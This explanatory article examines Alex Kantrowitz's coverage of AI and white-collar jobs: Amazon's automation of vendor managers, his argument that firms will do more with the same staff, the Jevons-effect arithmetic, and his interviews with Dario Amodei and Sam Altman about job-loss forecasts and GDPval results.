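# Alex Kantrowitz's coverage of AI's effect on jobs and white-collar work

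## Kantrowitz's background and his reporting on office automation at Amazon

Alex Kantrowitz is a journalist who covers the largest technology companies and how their software affects office work. He reported for Advertising Age, Forbes and BuzzFeed before going independent, according to Recruit Rockstars, a podcast that interviewed him. He then founded Big Technology, a newsletter with a podcast of the same name. By September 2020 he was also an on-air contributor at CNBC, according to the episode notes for The Jason & Scot Show's *Always Day One author Alex Kantrowitz* (2020). Much of his later thinking about AI and jobs, including his argument that companies will use AI to do more work with the same staff, starts from Amazon's effort to automate its own corporate offices.

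Kantrowitz reported on Amazon's office automation for his book *Always Day One* (2020), which draws on 130 interviews with insiders at the tech giants. "Day One" is Amazon's internal phrase for inventing as a startup does, with little regard for the business a company already has. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, has described Day Two as stasis, followed by decline and death. In a later newsletter post, *How Amazon Uses AI To Automate Work In Its Corporate Headquarters* (2022), Kantrowitz explained that he had wanted to share the giants' methods with companies that compete with them or want to copy the constructive parts. Looking for practices worth copying is a fair way to write a management book, but it differs from measuring what happened to a workforce.

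### Task automation and displacement

Kantrowitz's Amazon reporting is mostly about the difference between task automation and displacement, which people often confuse. Task automation means that software takes over some of the tasks that make up an office job. Displacement means that a worker loses a job, or never gets hired, because software does the work.

Whether task automation leads to displacement depends largely on what the employer does with the hours it frees. A company can give the same people other work, or it can hold output steady and employ fewer of them. It can cut those jobs slowly, without dismissing anyone, by leaving posts empty as people resign.

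Automation in Amazon's warehouses may prevent some jobs from ever being created. *Amazon's layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* (Del Rey, 2025) describes a New York Times investigation into internal plans to automate around 75% of operations, which might let the company avoid some 600,000 future hires. Amazon told the newspaper that the plans reflected the view of a single team. Del Rey rightly adds that declining to create jobs differs from cutting existing employees, but both count as displacement in the sense used here. So the absence of mass firings, which Kantrowitz stresses in the Amazon case, doesn't by itself show that nobody was displaced. Showing that would require knowing how many people did the work before and after automation, and where each of them went.

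### Hands off the Wheel

The program began with vendor managers, who decided what Amazon should stock in its warehouses before customers ordered. A vendor manager who worked with Tide, for example, would figure out how much detergent each warehouse needed, when it had to arrive and what Amazon should pay per unit, then negotiate with Tide and place the orders. Kantrowitz describes the job as prestigious and enjoyable in *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, TheWrap's excerpt from the book.

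In 2012 Amazon's senior leaders began asking whether people needed to do the company's forecasting, pricing and purchasing. They had many years of sales data, and shoppers are predictable. Neil Ackerman, a former Amazon general manager, told Kantrowitz that buyers are predictable too. He said they take a sales pitch, order some amount of the product and usually get the amount wrong. Staff called the effort to automate this work Project Yoda.

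Ralf Herbrich joined as director of machine learning in November 2012 and took on forecasting as one of his launch projects. His team, which varied from a few dozen scientists to more than 100, first tried textbook machine-learning methods. Herbrich said these worked on maybe 100 or 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million to forecast. A product that customers buy in volume every day leaves a long record to extrapolate from. But most products in a very large catalogue sell only occasionally, so their records are mostly zeros, and the standard methods failed on them.

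The team spent the next few years on trial and error. It used each new formula to simulate the previous year's orders, then compared the results with what Amazon's human buyers had achieved. This let Amazon see how the software compared with its staff before it changed anyone's job.

Once the forecasts were good enough, Amazon added them to the tools that vendor managers already used. Managers saw a predicted number of units for each region and could accept or ignore it. Herbrich told Kantrowitz that the staff used the predictions to "augment their decision-making," which seems a fair description of this stage.

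In 2015 the project was renamed Hands off the Wheel, and the system began placing orders by default unless a manager stepped in. Bloomberg had reported on this two years before the book came out, in an article that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), which describes overrides in more detail than the book does. At first, managers could easily overrule the software. If a brand was about to launch a marketing campaign, for example, they could raise the order to meet demand that the algorithm couldn't predict. Later, managers had to justify overrides, and the general push to automate made them reluctant to try. Kantrowitz adds that some manual interventions needed approval from a category manager, who was much more senior.

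Senior leaders added to the pressure by setting high targets for the share of retail employees' actions that should be automated. By 2018 the system was in routine use. Software assisted with or fully handled forecasting, pricing, purchasing and inventory planning, and Amazon had partly automated merchandising, marketing and even negotiation. Around 2016, according to the Bloomberg article, vendor managers stopped arranging "lightning deals," the short sales that move a lot of stock around holidays. Makers of handbags or phone accessories instead logged into a portal, which determined whether Amazon would accept the offer and how many units it would take.

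The same forecasts that helped Amazon's vendor managers in the early years later replaced their judgment. The main change in between was a management decision about who needed permission to act. This sequence matters for any claim that AI will assist workers. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told Kantrowitz that deciding what to buy is a buyer's job and that "that's slowly getting taken away too." But she told Bloomberg that the software was "a better model," and workers at Amazon were glad to be rid of inventory spreadsheets.

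Some employees foresaw that they were working themselves out of their jobs. A former employee whom Kantrowitz calls Tim remembered asking, at a meeting about the program's goals, whether the staff should look for other roles for that reason. People in the room laughed, but the presenter eventually conceded that human involvement would fall.

### What happened to the vendor managers

By Kantrowitz's account, the people whose tasks Amazon automated largely moved into product and program management, which at Amazon means developing new products and running projects across teams. In a September 2020 Harvard Business Review article, he recommended Amazon's example to other companies bringing in AI. Amazon (2020) summarized the article approvingly on its company blog, saying the aim had been to automate tasks rather than eliminate jobs, so that the company could reassign people to build new things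 and do more with the staff it had.

Amazon's endorsement proves little either way, since any employer would like that story told about itself. Reporting by others is more useful and less cheerful. MIT Technology Review's *Amazon's automation goes white collar* described a retail team that had shrunk, with many members leaving or finding other work at the company as they saw their jobs become marginal. Their moves match Kantrowitz's account, but his lesson leaves out the shrinking of the team. Some of those who left did well enough. Former retail staff found jobs or consulting work with brands that needed help selling on Amazon, and Kwon started a software and management company that provides such help.

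These accounts are less independent than they look because they share sources. The MIT Technology Review item is a brief digest that quotes Ackerman from Bloomberg's article. Ackerman and Kwon are the main named former employees in Bloomberg's report, and both also appear in Kantrowitz's book. The accounts agree about how the software worked and how it changed the job, and that part is solid. Nobody in them says how many staff moved, how many resigned and how many Amazon let go, so "largely moved" and "many left" could both be true of the same team.

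Automation was one of several things that shrank the retail team. Amazon runs a marketplace where outside merchants set their own prices and carry their own stock, and in 2015 the value of goods sold there overtook what the retail team sold. One of Bloomberg's sources put the marketplace's operating margin at 10%, against 5% for the retail team. At annual sales meetings, a category team of 15 people would see a single marketplace employee report faster growth. Amazon also put money into its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and its voice assistant, Alexa. Amazon had a rare round of layoffs in 2018, and Bloomberg's account doesn't include enough detail to separate the effect of the forecasting software from that of the marketplace.

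Amazon's growth probably did the most to make reassignment possible. When Bloomberg asked about the changes in 2018, Amazon replied that it had more than 16,000 corporate jobs open worldwide and had created 130,000 jobs the year before. A vendor manager whose job was shrinking could find thousands of vacancies in the same company. Kantrowitz presents reassignment as a choice that good managers make, but it was an unusually easy choice for Amazon at the time.

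He returned to the subject in a newsletter post of December 29, 2022, *What Happened To Amazon's Employees After AI Automated Their Work*, writing in the subtitle that Amazon had given these workers "inventive new roles" instead of firing them en masse. Between late 2022 and early 2023, Amazon eliminated about 27,000 corporate roles, according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs*. The cuts, which Amazon called restructuring, don't contradict what Kantrowitz had reported about vendor managers several years earlier. But they do suggest that by the time he republished the story, Amazon could no longer find new roles for almost anyone who needed one.

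### Amazon's job cuts of 2025 and 2026

Larger cuts followed. In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees in a memo that the company would need fewer people in some of today's jobs and more in others. He was unsure of the net effect over the long run but expected efficiency gains from AI to reduce the total corporate workforce "in the next few years" (Fortune, 2025). That expectation is close to the reverse of the 2020 lesson.

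Four months later Amazon announced it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs, and in January 2026 it announced 16,000 more cuts. CRN put the combined 30,000 at about 9% of a corporate staff of roughly 350,000. The cuts did not target warehouse workers, who make up most of Amazon's more than 1.5 million employees.

Amazon's explanations mostly concerned structure. In the October memo, published by Amazon, human resources chief Beth Galetti wrote of reducing bureaucracy, removing layers and moving resources to the company's "biggest bets." Galetti also wrote that AI lets companies innovate much faster, and gave this as a reason for Amazon to organize "more leanly." The January memo (Amazon, 2026) repeats the points about layers and bureaucracy but doesn't mention AI. Jassy was blunter on an October earnings call, saying the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least" (Axios,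 *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI*, 2025). Jassy attributed them to culture and the layers that build up when a company grows fast. DW likewise pointed to Amazon's recruiting during the pandemic surge in demand.

Jassy's June forecast and October denial are compatible if one takes "not right now" at face value, though a chief executive might prefer to talk about management layers in the week of a layoff. Company statements are weak evidence either way, because a firm can cite AI to look modern or avoid the subject to look humane. Del Rey, who had reported on Amazon since 2013, judged it likely an oversimplification to attribute the October cuts entirely or even mostly to AI replacing workers, and wrote in November 2025 that such replacement had "yet to materialize at scale." That judgment is now a year old, and AI agents have improved a good deal since.

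AI can also lead to job losses without automating any tasks. The "biggest bets" in the October memo include the tens of billions of dollars a year that Amazon spends on data centers and other computing infrastructure. A company can cut staff to help pay for that infrastructure even if software does none of their work. Those workers lose their jobs because of AI in a loose sense, but they don't fit the definition of displacement above, and the Hands off the Wheel case is of little use for understanding them.

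The cuts do undermine the idea that reassignment was Amazon's settled practice. According to CRN, the October 2025 layoffs included senior program managers, principal designers, applied scientists and software engineers. Program management was one of the two fields that, by Kantrowitz's account, vendor managers moved into in the 2010s. There is no evidence that any of the same people lost their jobs, but the role was no longer safe. Amazon still offered reassignment in a reduced form, giving most of the affected employees 90 days to look for another position inside the company, and severance pay and other support to those who found none.

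*Amazon's 57,000 job cuts and the toll on those left* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that Amazon had cut more than 57,000 corporate jobs since 2022, about 16% of its corporate workforce. The outside job market had worsened too. Brands had once been eager to hire people like Kwon, but job searches that used to take four months were now taking twelve to eighteen. Those who kept their jobs reported heavier workloads. For them, "more with the people on staff" had come to mean covering for colleagues who had left, which was not what Kantrowitz recommended in 2020.

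Amazon is still hiring. The journalist Casey Newton interviewed the head of AWS for *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns and junior employees*, and Galetti promised recruitment in strategic areas in both memos. In January, Galetti wrote that broad reductions every few months were "not our plan." In early December 2026, the company confirmed another round of job cuts, affecting fewer than 1,000 employees across Kindle, books, human resources and Amazon Business, which sells to companies (Betz, 2026, *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*). A cut of that size, ten months after the last big one, is arguably consistent with what Galetti wrote.

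## His argument that companies will use AI to do more work with the same staff

Amazon could find new work for its vendor managers because it was growing quickly and had thousands of vacancies. Kantrowitz made a similar claim about companies in general in *Wait, ChatGPT Didn't Take My Job?* (August 2023), which he wrote with Douglas Gorman for Big Technology, in partnership with The Boston Globe's Ideas section. They argued that AI's reputation as a job killer was misleading, because companies would probably use it to "get more done with the same number of people."

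The article starts from the failed prediction that AI would threaten the jobs of lawyers, entry-level engineers and journalists almost as soon as it could read, write and code. In the version that TheWrap carried, Kantrowitz and Gorman wrote that eight months after the release of ChatGPT, companies were adopting AI widely and the mass firings hadn't come. US unemployment was 3.5%. They concluded that the path to mass unemployment "isn't simple."

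That was true, but eight months is a short time for a company to reorganize itself. Amazon needed about three years to get from its first forecasting experiments to software that placed orders by default. The 3.5% figure was evidence against the fastest predictions of job loss but little help in judging slower ones. It also didn't show whether companies were getting more done with the same people or had barely started using the tools.

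People the two reporters interviewed gave reasons for companies to keep their staff. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu said that areas that automated rapidly "don't deliver the types of returns that they promised" and that "humans are underrated." MIT News quotes him from a Globe article by the pair, apparently this one. Another interviewee said the tools could do roughly one discrete task at a time before a human had to review the result. Birchler quotes this person in *ChatGPT still hasn't taken all those jobs*, from what seems to be the same article under a different headline. These points explain why a company might still need its staff, but not where the additional work would come from.

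### How much more work there has to be

Kantrowitz's argument requires a firm's output to grow as much as its output per worker. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and AI raises output per worker by 25% (these figures are invented, not Kantrowitz's). The number of workers it needs is 100 × (1 + growth in output) ÷ 1.25. If output stays fixed, the firm needs 80 workers. If output rises by 25%, it needs all 100, which is the outcome Kantrowitz and Gorman predicted. If output rises by 40%, it needs 112 and has to hire.

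Customers have to buy the additional output, and they usually need a lower price to do so. Each unit now takes only four-fifths as much labor, so if wages are the firm's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, its price falls by 20%. Customers must then buy 25% more to keep 100 people busy, which leaves their total spending unchanged. If they spend less, the firm needs fewer people. If wages are only half of the firm's costs, the price falls by just 10%, but customers still have to buy 25% more, so their total spending has to rise by 12.5%. A firm that pays a lot for its AI has even less of a saving to pass on.

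Economists call the favorable outcome the Jevons effect, in which cheaper production raises demand so much that total use of an input does not fall. The British economist William Stanley Jevons described it for coal in 1865. James Watt's steam engine got more than twice as much power from a given amount of coal, yet demand for coal tripled, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If all of that coal had gone into such engines, the work they did must have grown more than sixfold. People have also used the effect to explain why efficient cars may not save fuel and why building more highway lanes fails to end congestion, according to Planet Money (2025).

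When the Jevons paradox is applied to jobs, labor takes the place of coal. Angelo (2026) reports in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, calls this the "Jevons employment effect." Slok expects cheaper legal, consulting and financial services to expand those markets until they employ more people than before. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used the same idea, though Fortune (2026) reports that he immediately added that the speed of AI complicates it.

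The more productive workers become, the more demand has to grow to keep them all employed. Newport considers a programmer who can do the work of five. A company could fire 80% of its programmers, or software could become so cheap that many more people and organizations pay for their own. Keeping all the programmers would require demand for five times as much software. *When AI Assists Workers, It Is Displacing Them* (2023), from the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank, made the pessimistic version of this point less than two weeks after Kantrowitz and Gorman's article. Its example is a lawyer who checks a brief that AI has drafted instead of writing it from scratch. If lawyers produce twice as much, clients need half as many of them unless demand grows. The arithmetic seems right, so describing AI as an assistant doesn't show whether jobs will be lost.

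It is easier for one firm to sell an additional 25% than for a whole industry to do so. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, made much the same case as Kantrowitz three months earlier, in a passage that Willison (2023) quoted. Mollick argued that companies which put their newly productive workers to use should be able to dominate companies that produce the same amount with fewer people. That gives managers a good reason to expand, but if a firm wins its additional 25% by taking customers from a rival, it protects its own 100 workers and puts the rival's workers at risk. Kantrowitz and Gorman's claim about what companies will do can therefore hold for the successful ones even while employment in the industry falls.

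A constant headcount is also better for people who already have jobs than for people looking for their first one. If a firm that used to add five junior staff a year now grows without adding any, it is getting more done with the same number of people, but it is still displacing the five it would have hired each year.

### Limits on demand

Coal was a favorable case because steam power opened up uses that hadn't existed before. Angelo doubts that office work is similar. If legal memos and consulting decks get cheaper, clients might buy work they couldn't afford before, or they might already have been getting most of what they wanted. The answer probably varies a lot by task. A company will still file its annual accounts once a year if the price halves, but it may well have a long list of software that it has never had the money to build.

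Earlier office technology had mixed effects on employment. Maksymov, the accounting professor whose argument The Philadelphia Inquirer describes, points out that employment grew faster in every major occupational group that adopted computers heavily than in groups that didn't. Angelo describes a worse outcome for bookkeepers. Accounting software eliminated many of their jobs while the accounting industry grew, and the growth went to a smaller number of higher-skilled accountants. Cash machines didn't increase bank teller employment in the long run either.

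Both can be right, since a broad occupational group can grow while particular jobs inside it disappear. Maksymov's comparison also does not show whether computers caused the growth, because fields that were expanding anyway had more reason and more money to buy them. The bookkeepers are the more troubling precedent for entry-level white-collar jobs, because an industry can show a Jevons effect overall and still need few of the people who did its routine work.

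### Managers who prefer to cut costs

Demand only gives a firm the opportunity to expand, and its managers can decline it. The firm in the example could hold its output steady, employ 80 people and keep the other 20 salaries as profit. By 2024 several large companies seemed to be doing something like this. Fortune (2024) reported that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, would pause hiring for 7,800 roles because AI could do the work, and that Google had laid off ad-sales staff partly because new AI tools let customers manage their own campaigns. BlackRock, the asset manager, said it would eliminate about 600 positions, with AI as one of several reasons.

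Cutting staff can be difficult in practice, however. The Wharton professor Peter Cappelli, writing in Fortune (2026), gives the example of school principals who spend 20% of their time preparing reports. If AI takes over the reports, a school system can't eliminate a fifth of each principal's position, but it can give principals new work. The same applies to the invented firm, where a worker who produces 25% more can finish the old workload in 80% of the time. Managers can find 20 posts to eliminate if all 100 people do the same job in one office, but if they do 100 different jobs, each person has a free day a week and there is no obvious post to cut.

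Mollick also argues that workers who fear replacement hide how they use AI, while those who trust their employer to keep them will teach their colleagues. A company that cuts staff early may therefore learn less about what the technology can do.

The experience of Dun & Bradstreet, a business data company, closely fits Kantrowitz's argument. Its chief technology officer, Mike Manos, told Fortune (2026) that a product on course to take 24 to 36 months took six once the team used AI. Manos moved the developers to additional projects instead of cutting staff. This is one executive's account of his own department, and software teams tend to have more ideas than time to build them. Even so, if every project sped up that much, the team would need four to six times as many projects to stay busy.

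Chief executives' stated intentions have moved closer to Kantrowitz's view. Tech Brew reports figures from the consultancy EY-Parthenon showing that the share of chief executives who expected AI to reduce headcount fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 24% that December. It also reports that Ford was rehiring engineers to fix quality problems that automation couldn't solve, the sort of disappointment Acemoglu described. IBM announced in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring, according to Angelo. But executives' expectations can change quickly, and Amazon announced its large corporate job cuts in October 2025, near the end of the period the survey figures cover.

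### When AI can do the additional work too

The comparison with coal assumes that AI will still need workers, just as Watt's more efficient engine still needed coal. This is a weakness that matters more as AI improves. The technology analyst Benedict Evans made the same assumption in *AI and the automation of work* in July 2023. He expected AI to destroy, create and multiply jobs much as typewriters and mainframes had, because the machine lets a person do ten times the work "but you need the person."

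Suppose instead that the invented firm's output rises by 40%, but AI produces all of the additional units without help. The firm still needs only 80 people, and the other 20 won't be brought back however much demand grows. Lower prices or new products might solve the problem of limited demand, but this problem gets worse as the software improves.

Technology that helps workers can later replace them. In Fortune's 2024 article, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey gives the example of street lighting, where new technology first helped the workers and later eliminated their jobs. A milder version of this happened to Amazon's vendor managers. They could ignore forecasts until Hands off the Wheel turned those forecasts into orders, which they had to justify changing.

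An interviewee in Kantrowitz's article said this wouldn't happen soon because AI could handle only one task at a time. That was a fair description of chatbots in 2023, but AI agents now carry out long sequences of steps on their own, so the argument can no longer rely on that limitation.

Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, offers a stronger reply. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, he argues from the history of innovation that automation never takes over everything, and that well-paid work concentrates in the bottlenecks only people can clear. Whether enough bottlenecks remain to employ most current office workers is an empirical question that can't be settled from history, because AI keeps acquiring new skills.

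Jones also makes an exception for mediocre AI, which he considers the nightmare scenario. The arithmetic above suggests that software just good enough to replace a worker, but hardly cheaper, could eliminate the job without lowering the price, leaving customers no reason to buy more. Acemoglu's remark about disappointing returns therefore supports Kantrowitz only if managers notice the poor returns and keep their staff.

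### The debate with Albert Wenger

Kantrowitz defended his view in January 2024 on the Big Technology Podcast episode *Will AI Really Take Our Jobs?* against Albert Wenger, a partner at the venture capital firm Union Square Ventures and author of *The World After Capital*. The show's summary calls the setup unusual because the journalist was the less worried of the two. Kantrowitz argued that there was less to fear from AI automating jobs than the popular narrative suggested. Wenger argued that AI would definitely automate jobs and that society should work out how to adjust.

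Those positions are closer than they sound, because some job loss can be certain while mass unemployment remains unlikely. The following month's news was consistent with both. Kahn (2024) wrote in a Fortune newsletter that Google had cut ad-sales staff and the language-learning company Duolingo had cut contractors as AI took on some of their work. He expected companies to hire more cautiously, but wrote that mass unemployment was "nowhere in sight."

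Wenger can be right about large and lasting job losses only if at least one of the problems above is widespread. Neither the opening of the 2023 article nor the summary of the debate mentions limits on demand, which is probably the most important gap in the case for keeping the same staff. Kantrowitz did take a position on managers, since his main claim is a prediction about how companies will choose to use AI. His article also touched on AI doing the additional work, through the interviewee who said people had to review each task. Wenger's stated position was about the outcome and is compatible with any of the three problems.

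In *The AI Labor Debate*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil traces most disagreement of this kind to two disputes. The first is over how fast AI will improve and how much obstacles will slow companies' adoption of it. The second is over how much new work AI will create, and how soon. Kantrowitz's 2023 argument drew on both, since he said that AI tools still needed supervision and that companies would find more work to do. The point about supervision has since weakened, so his argument now depends more on companies finding more work.

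The second half of the episode covered Wenger's five-year experiment with universal basic income, which means regular cash payments to everyone. The policy fits Wenger's forecast because people receive the money whether or not they have a job. If 80 people produce what 100 used to, output stays the same, but 20 people lose their wages and the firm's owners or customers get the savings. A government could tax part of those savings and pay it out. If Kantrowitz is right and most people keep their jobs, most of the payments would go to people who still earn a salary, and supporting only those out of work would cost much less than paying everyone.

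## Dario Amodei's job-loss warning and Kantrowitz's interviews with AI company leaders

In May 2025, sixteen months after Kantrowitz debated Wenger, Dario Amodei said in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He named technology, finance, law and consulting among the fields at risk, and said AI companies and the government should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming.

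### What Amodei told Axios

Amodei said the job losses "could" happen, and Axios reported no probability. The period he gave began in May 2026 and ends in May 2030, more than three years from now.

The two figures are also separate claims. US unemployment was a little over 4% at the time. If entry-level white-collar jobs were a tenth of all jobs (an invented share), losing half of them would raise unemployment by about five percentage points, to roughly 9%, assuming nobody found other work. For unemployment to reach 20%, these jobs would have to be a much larger share of employment, or the losses would have to spread to experienced staff and other occupations. Axios didn't report how Amodei arrived at either number.

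Axios described a sequence in which employers stop creating new jobs, then stop filling vacant ones, and finally replace people with AI agents. Anthropic's research showed that people were still using AI mainly to help them do their jobs, but Amodei expected companies to move toward having AI do the job itself in "as little as a couple of years or less."

Amazon took three years to make that change for its vendor managers, in one part of its business, so the short end of Amodei's range looks too fast for the whole economy. But Amazon had to build its forecasting software from scratch, while a company today can rent a general-purpose agent.

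### The July 2025 profile and interview

Kantrowitz took up the warning in a profile of Amodei for Big Technology (2025), for which he did more than two dozen interviews. His podcast conversation with Amodei followed a day later, on July 30, and The Singju Post (2025) published a transcript. Kantrowitz opened with the jobs claim, but he asked Amodei "What's gotten into you?" after also raising two other controversies, over chip exports and a coding startup that had lost access to Claude.

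Amodei responded that Anthropic had a duty to warn the world about possible downsides. He said the company backed up its claims as best it could, but that they were often extrapolations "where no one can be sure."

Kantrowitz suggested that the urgency came from Amodei's unusually short timeline. Amodei replied that the technology was easier to predict than how society would use it, including when companies would deploy AI and how much they would spend. But he still saw a 20–25% chance that models would stop improving at some point in the next two years. If that happened, he said, his warnings would seem "totally silly."

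So by his own account, the job losses had at most a 75–80% chance of happening, before accounting for what employers might do. He was less sure about deployment, the part of the forecast that most directly concerns jobs, and gave no number for it.

The models haven't stalled so far. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 14.6% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The following year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on the same tier.

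### The one-sixteenth example

When Kantrowitz asked why anyone should believe his timeline, Amodei gave the example of something that doubles every six months. Two years before it reaches its goal, it is only one sixteenth of the way there, because four doublings remain. A year before, it is a quarter of the way there, so people who judge by its progress so far will be surprised by how soon it reaches the goal.

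The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the doubling continues and that we know where the goal is. No one can tell from the 6% figure alone whether the curve is about to take off or flatten. Amodei's evidence was past growth, including Anthropic's revenue, which had gone from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to an annual rate above $4 billion by mid-2025. Revenue is better evidence of deployment than test scores are, since customers have to pay. But revenue can grow without job losses if customers buy AI to help staff they intend to keep.

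Kantrowitz pressed Amodei on whether scaling up models was bringing diminishing returns. Amodei pointed to SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, where scores had risen from about 3% to between 72% and 80% in roughly eighteen months. He had already conceded that progress was slower on more subjective tasks, which he called a temporary obstacle. Kantrowitz didn't ask about that concession, though it matters a good deal for law and consulting, where there is often no automatic test of whether a memo is good. Brockman was even firmer in a later interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said the question of how far text models could go had been "definitively answered," and that they would reach AGI, or human-level AI.

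Kantrowitz's best challenge to Amodei was about continual learning. He quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that a language model is stuck with the abilities it has "out of the box," whereas people improve as they work. Amodei asked Kantrowitz to imagine a Nobel laureate who couldn't absorb new textbooks, and said that ten million of them would still make many breakthroughs in biology. That is probably true, but an employer hires a trainee partly for what the trainee will know about its clients in two years. Amodei's other reply, that models learn within a single conversation, fits office work better. He saw no reason a conversation couldn't hold 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime.

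### What Kantrowitz didn't ask

These were good questions about what AI would be able to do. But the 50% was Amodei's most newsworthy number that year, and Kantrowitz never asked how Amodei had derived it, what counted as an entry-level job, or whether it included jobs that employers leave unfilled. He also didn't raise his own 2023 argument that companies would use AI to get more done with the same staff. Much of the rest of the interview covered Anthropic's finances, its rivals and Amodei's early life, which is reasonable for a conversation recorded as part of a profile.

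Near the end, Amodei volunteered that Anthropic had an economic research council, gave grants to researchers, and tracked the use of its models in an economic index. Usage data can show which tasks people give to Claude, but not how many jobs disappear as a result, because that depends on how employers respond.

The profile has a similar gap. Kantrowitz reported that Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic, had used Anthropic's models to cut the time needed to compile a regulatory report from fifteen days to ten minutes, but he didn't report what happened to the people who used to do that work. Amazon's vendor managers never saw task automation on this scale.

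He did show how much money depends on AI doing office work. Ravi Mhatre, the investor who led a $3.5 billion funding round for Anthropic, had estimated that AI capable of knowledge work could be a market of $15–20 trillion. Revenue on that scale would have to come from a much larger economy, from money that companies now spend on salaries, or from both. Amodei had suggested a "token tax" to Axios that would give the government perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models, to be redistributed. Axios wrote that such a tax could raise trillions. If AI captured the entire market Mhatre described, the tax would bring in $450–600 billion a year, so raising trillions would take at least a couple of years.

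Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief scientist, went further than Amodei in one respect by putting the chance that AI would become capable of all knowledge work at 50%. He told Kantrowitz that this included training AI models. "Maybe people like me won't really have much to do," he said, before adding that it was more complicated than that. Kaplan's 50% is the probability that AI will gain an ability, while Amodei's is a share of jobs. Kaplan mentioned "two or three years" when talking about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, but added that it could take much longer.

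Kantrowitz wrote that some of this theoretical talk clearly helped Anthropic market its services, but that AI now coded well enough that the talk no longer felt "completely insane." He also raised the possibility that AI would plateau and wipe out its investors.

### Sam Altman's "not a jobs doomer"

Kantrowitz's interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came out on December 18, 2025. Hiner (2025), in *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6*, ranked Altman's answer on jobs as the most important quote of the interview: "I am not a jobs doomer," because "you just don't bet against evolutionary biology." Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, quotes what seems to be the same remark as "not a long-term jobs doomer." Altman's point about biology is presumably that people will always want things from one another and find ways to be useful.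 The qualifier "long-term" matters because that may well be right over several decades, but it won't help a graduate looking for a first job next year.

Altman was also enthusiastic about automation in the same conversation. According to TeamDay's summary of the episode, *Sam Altman* (2025), he thought a lot about how to automate every function at OpenAI, including his own. He described GPT-5.2, released a week earlier, as a coworker you could give an hour's worth of tasks and get back something you liked better "74 or 70% of time."

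*I Spoke With Sam Altman* lists seven takeaways from the interview, covering memory, emotional bonds with chatbots, devices, the next model, infrastructure, sales to businesses and a stock market listing. None is about jobs, so Kantrowitz seems to have found other parts of the interview more interesting.

### What the 74% measures

Altman's percentages came from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 largely digital occupations in nine big sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. The published results come from 220 of the 1,320 tasks. A grader from the same occupation reads the request and its reference files, then ranks the finished work without knowing whether a person or a model produced each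 version. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average.

OpenAI measures the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties. The ties and losses below are calculated by subtraction from the figures OpenAI published with GPT-5.2.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 70.9% |
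| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 74.1% |

Altman's phrase "something you like better" therefore overstates the result. Graders preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work 60% of the time. Ties count in the model's favor, so a model exactly as good as the experts would score 57% if 14% of comparisons were ties. GPT-5.2 Pro still scored well above that. But graders are not very consistent. Patwardhan and colleagues found that two human experts agreed only 71% of the time.

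GDPval tests single pieces of work and gives the model all the background it needs in the request, so the results don't mean that AI could do 74% of jobs, or 74% of anyone's job. It excludes tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people, and models did worse when the researchers gave them less context. Junior staff probably get more of their work as well-defined tasks than their managers do, because someone senior has already decided what is needed. If so, the results are more worrying for entry-level white-collar jobs than for more senior ones.

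Somebody also has to find the quarter of cases in which the model's work is worse. Suppose an expert spends an hour checking each piece of work and seven hours redoing each bad one from scratch. The average task then takes 1 + 0.26 × 7, or about 2.8 hours, so the expert completes two and a half times as many tasks. That is still a large gain, though far less than the elevenfold speedup OpenAI reported for the model alone. A firm that did only such tasks would have to sell two and a half times as much work to keep all its experts. The real saving could be higher, since a client might accept slightly worse work at a fraction of the price, or lower, if the errors are expensive.

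More recent scores come from Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and runs its own version of GDPval. In June 2026 it ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first with 1890, ahead of GPT-5.5. That rating uses a different scale, so it isn't comparable with the 74%, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since then. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object that GDPval picks its fields by their share of the economy, although AI's impact is concentrated in a few of them. Their rival test, which GPT-6.2 Astra leads, covers areas such as chip design and quantitative trading. It may be the better choice for tracking the best models, but GDPval's breadth is an advantage for questions about employment.

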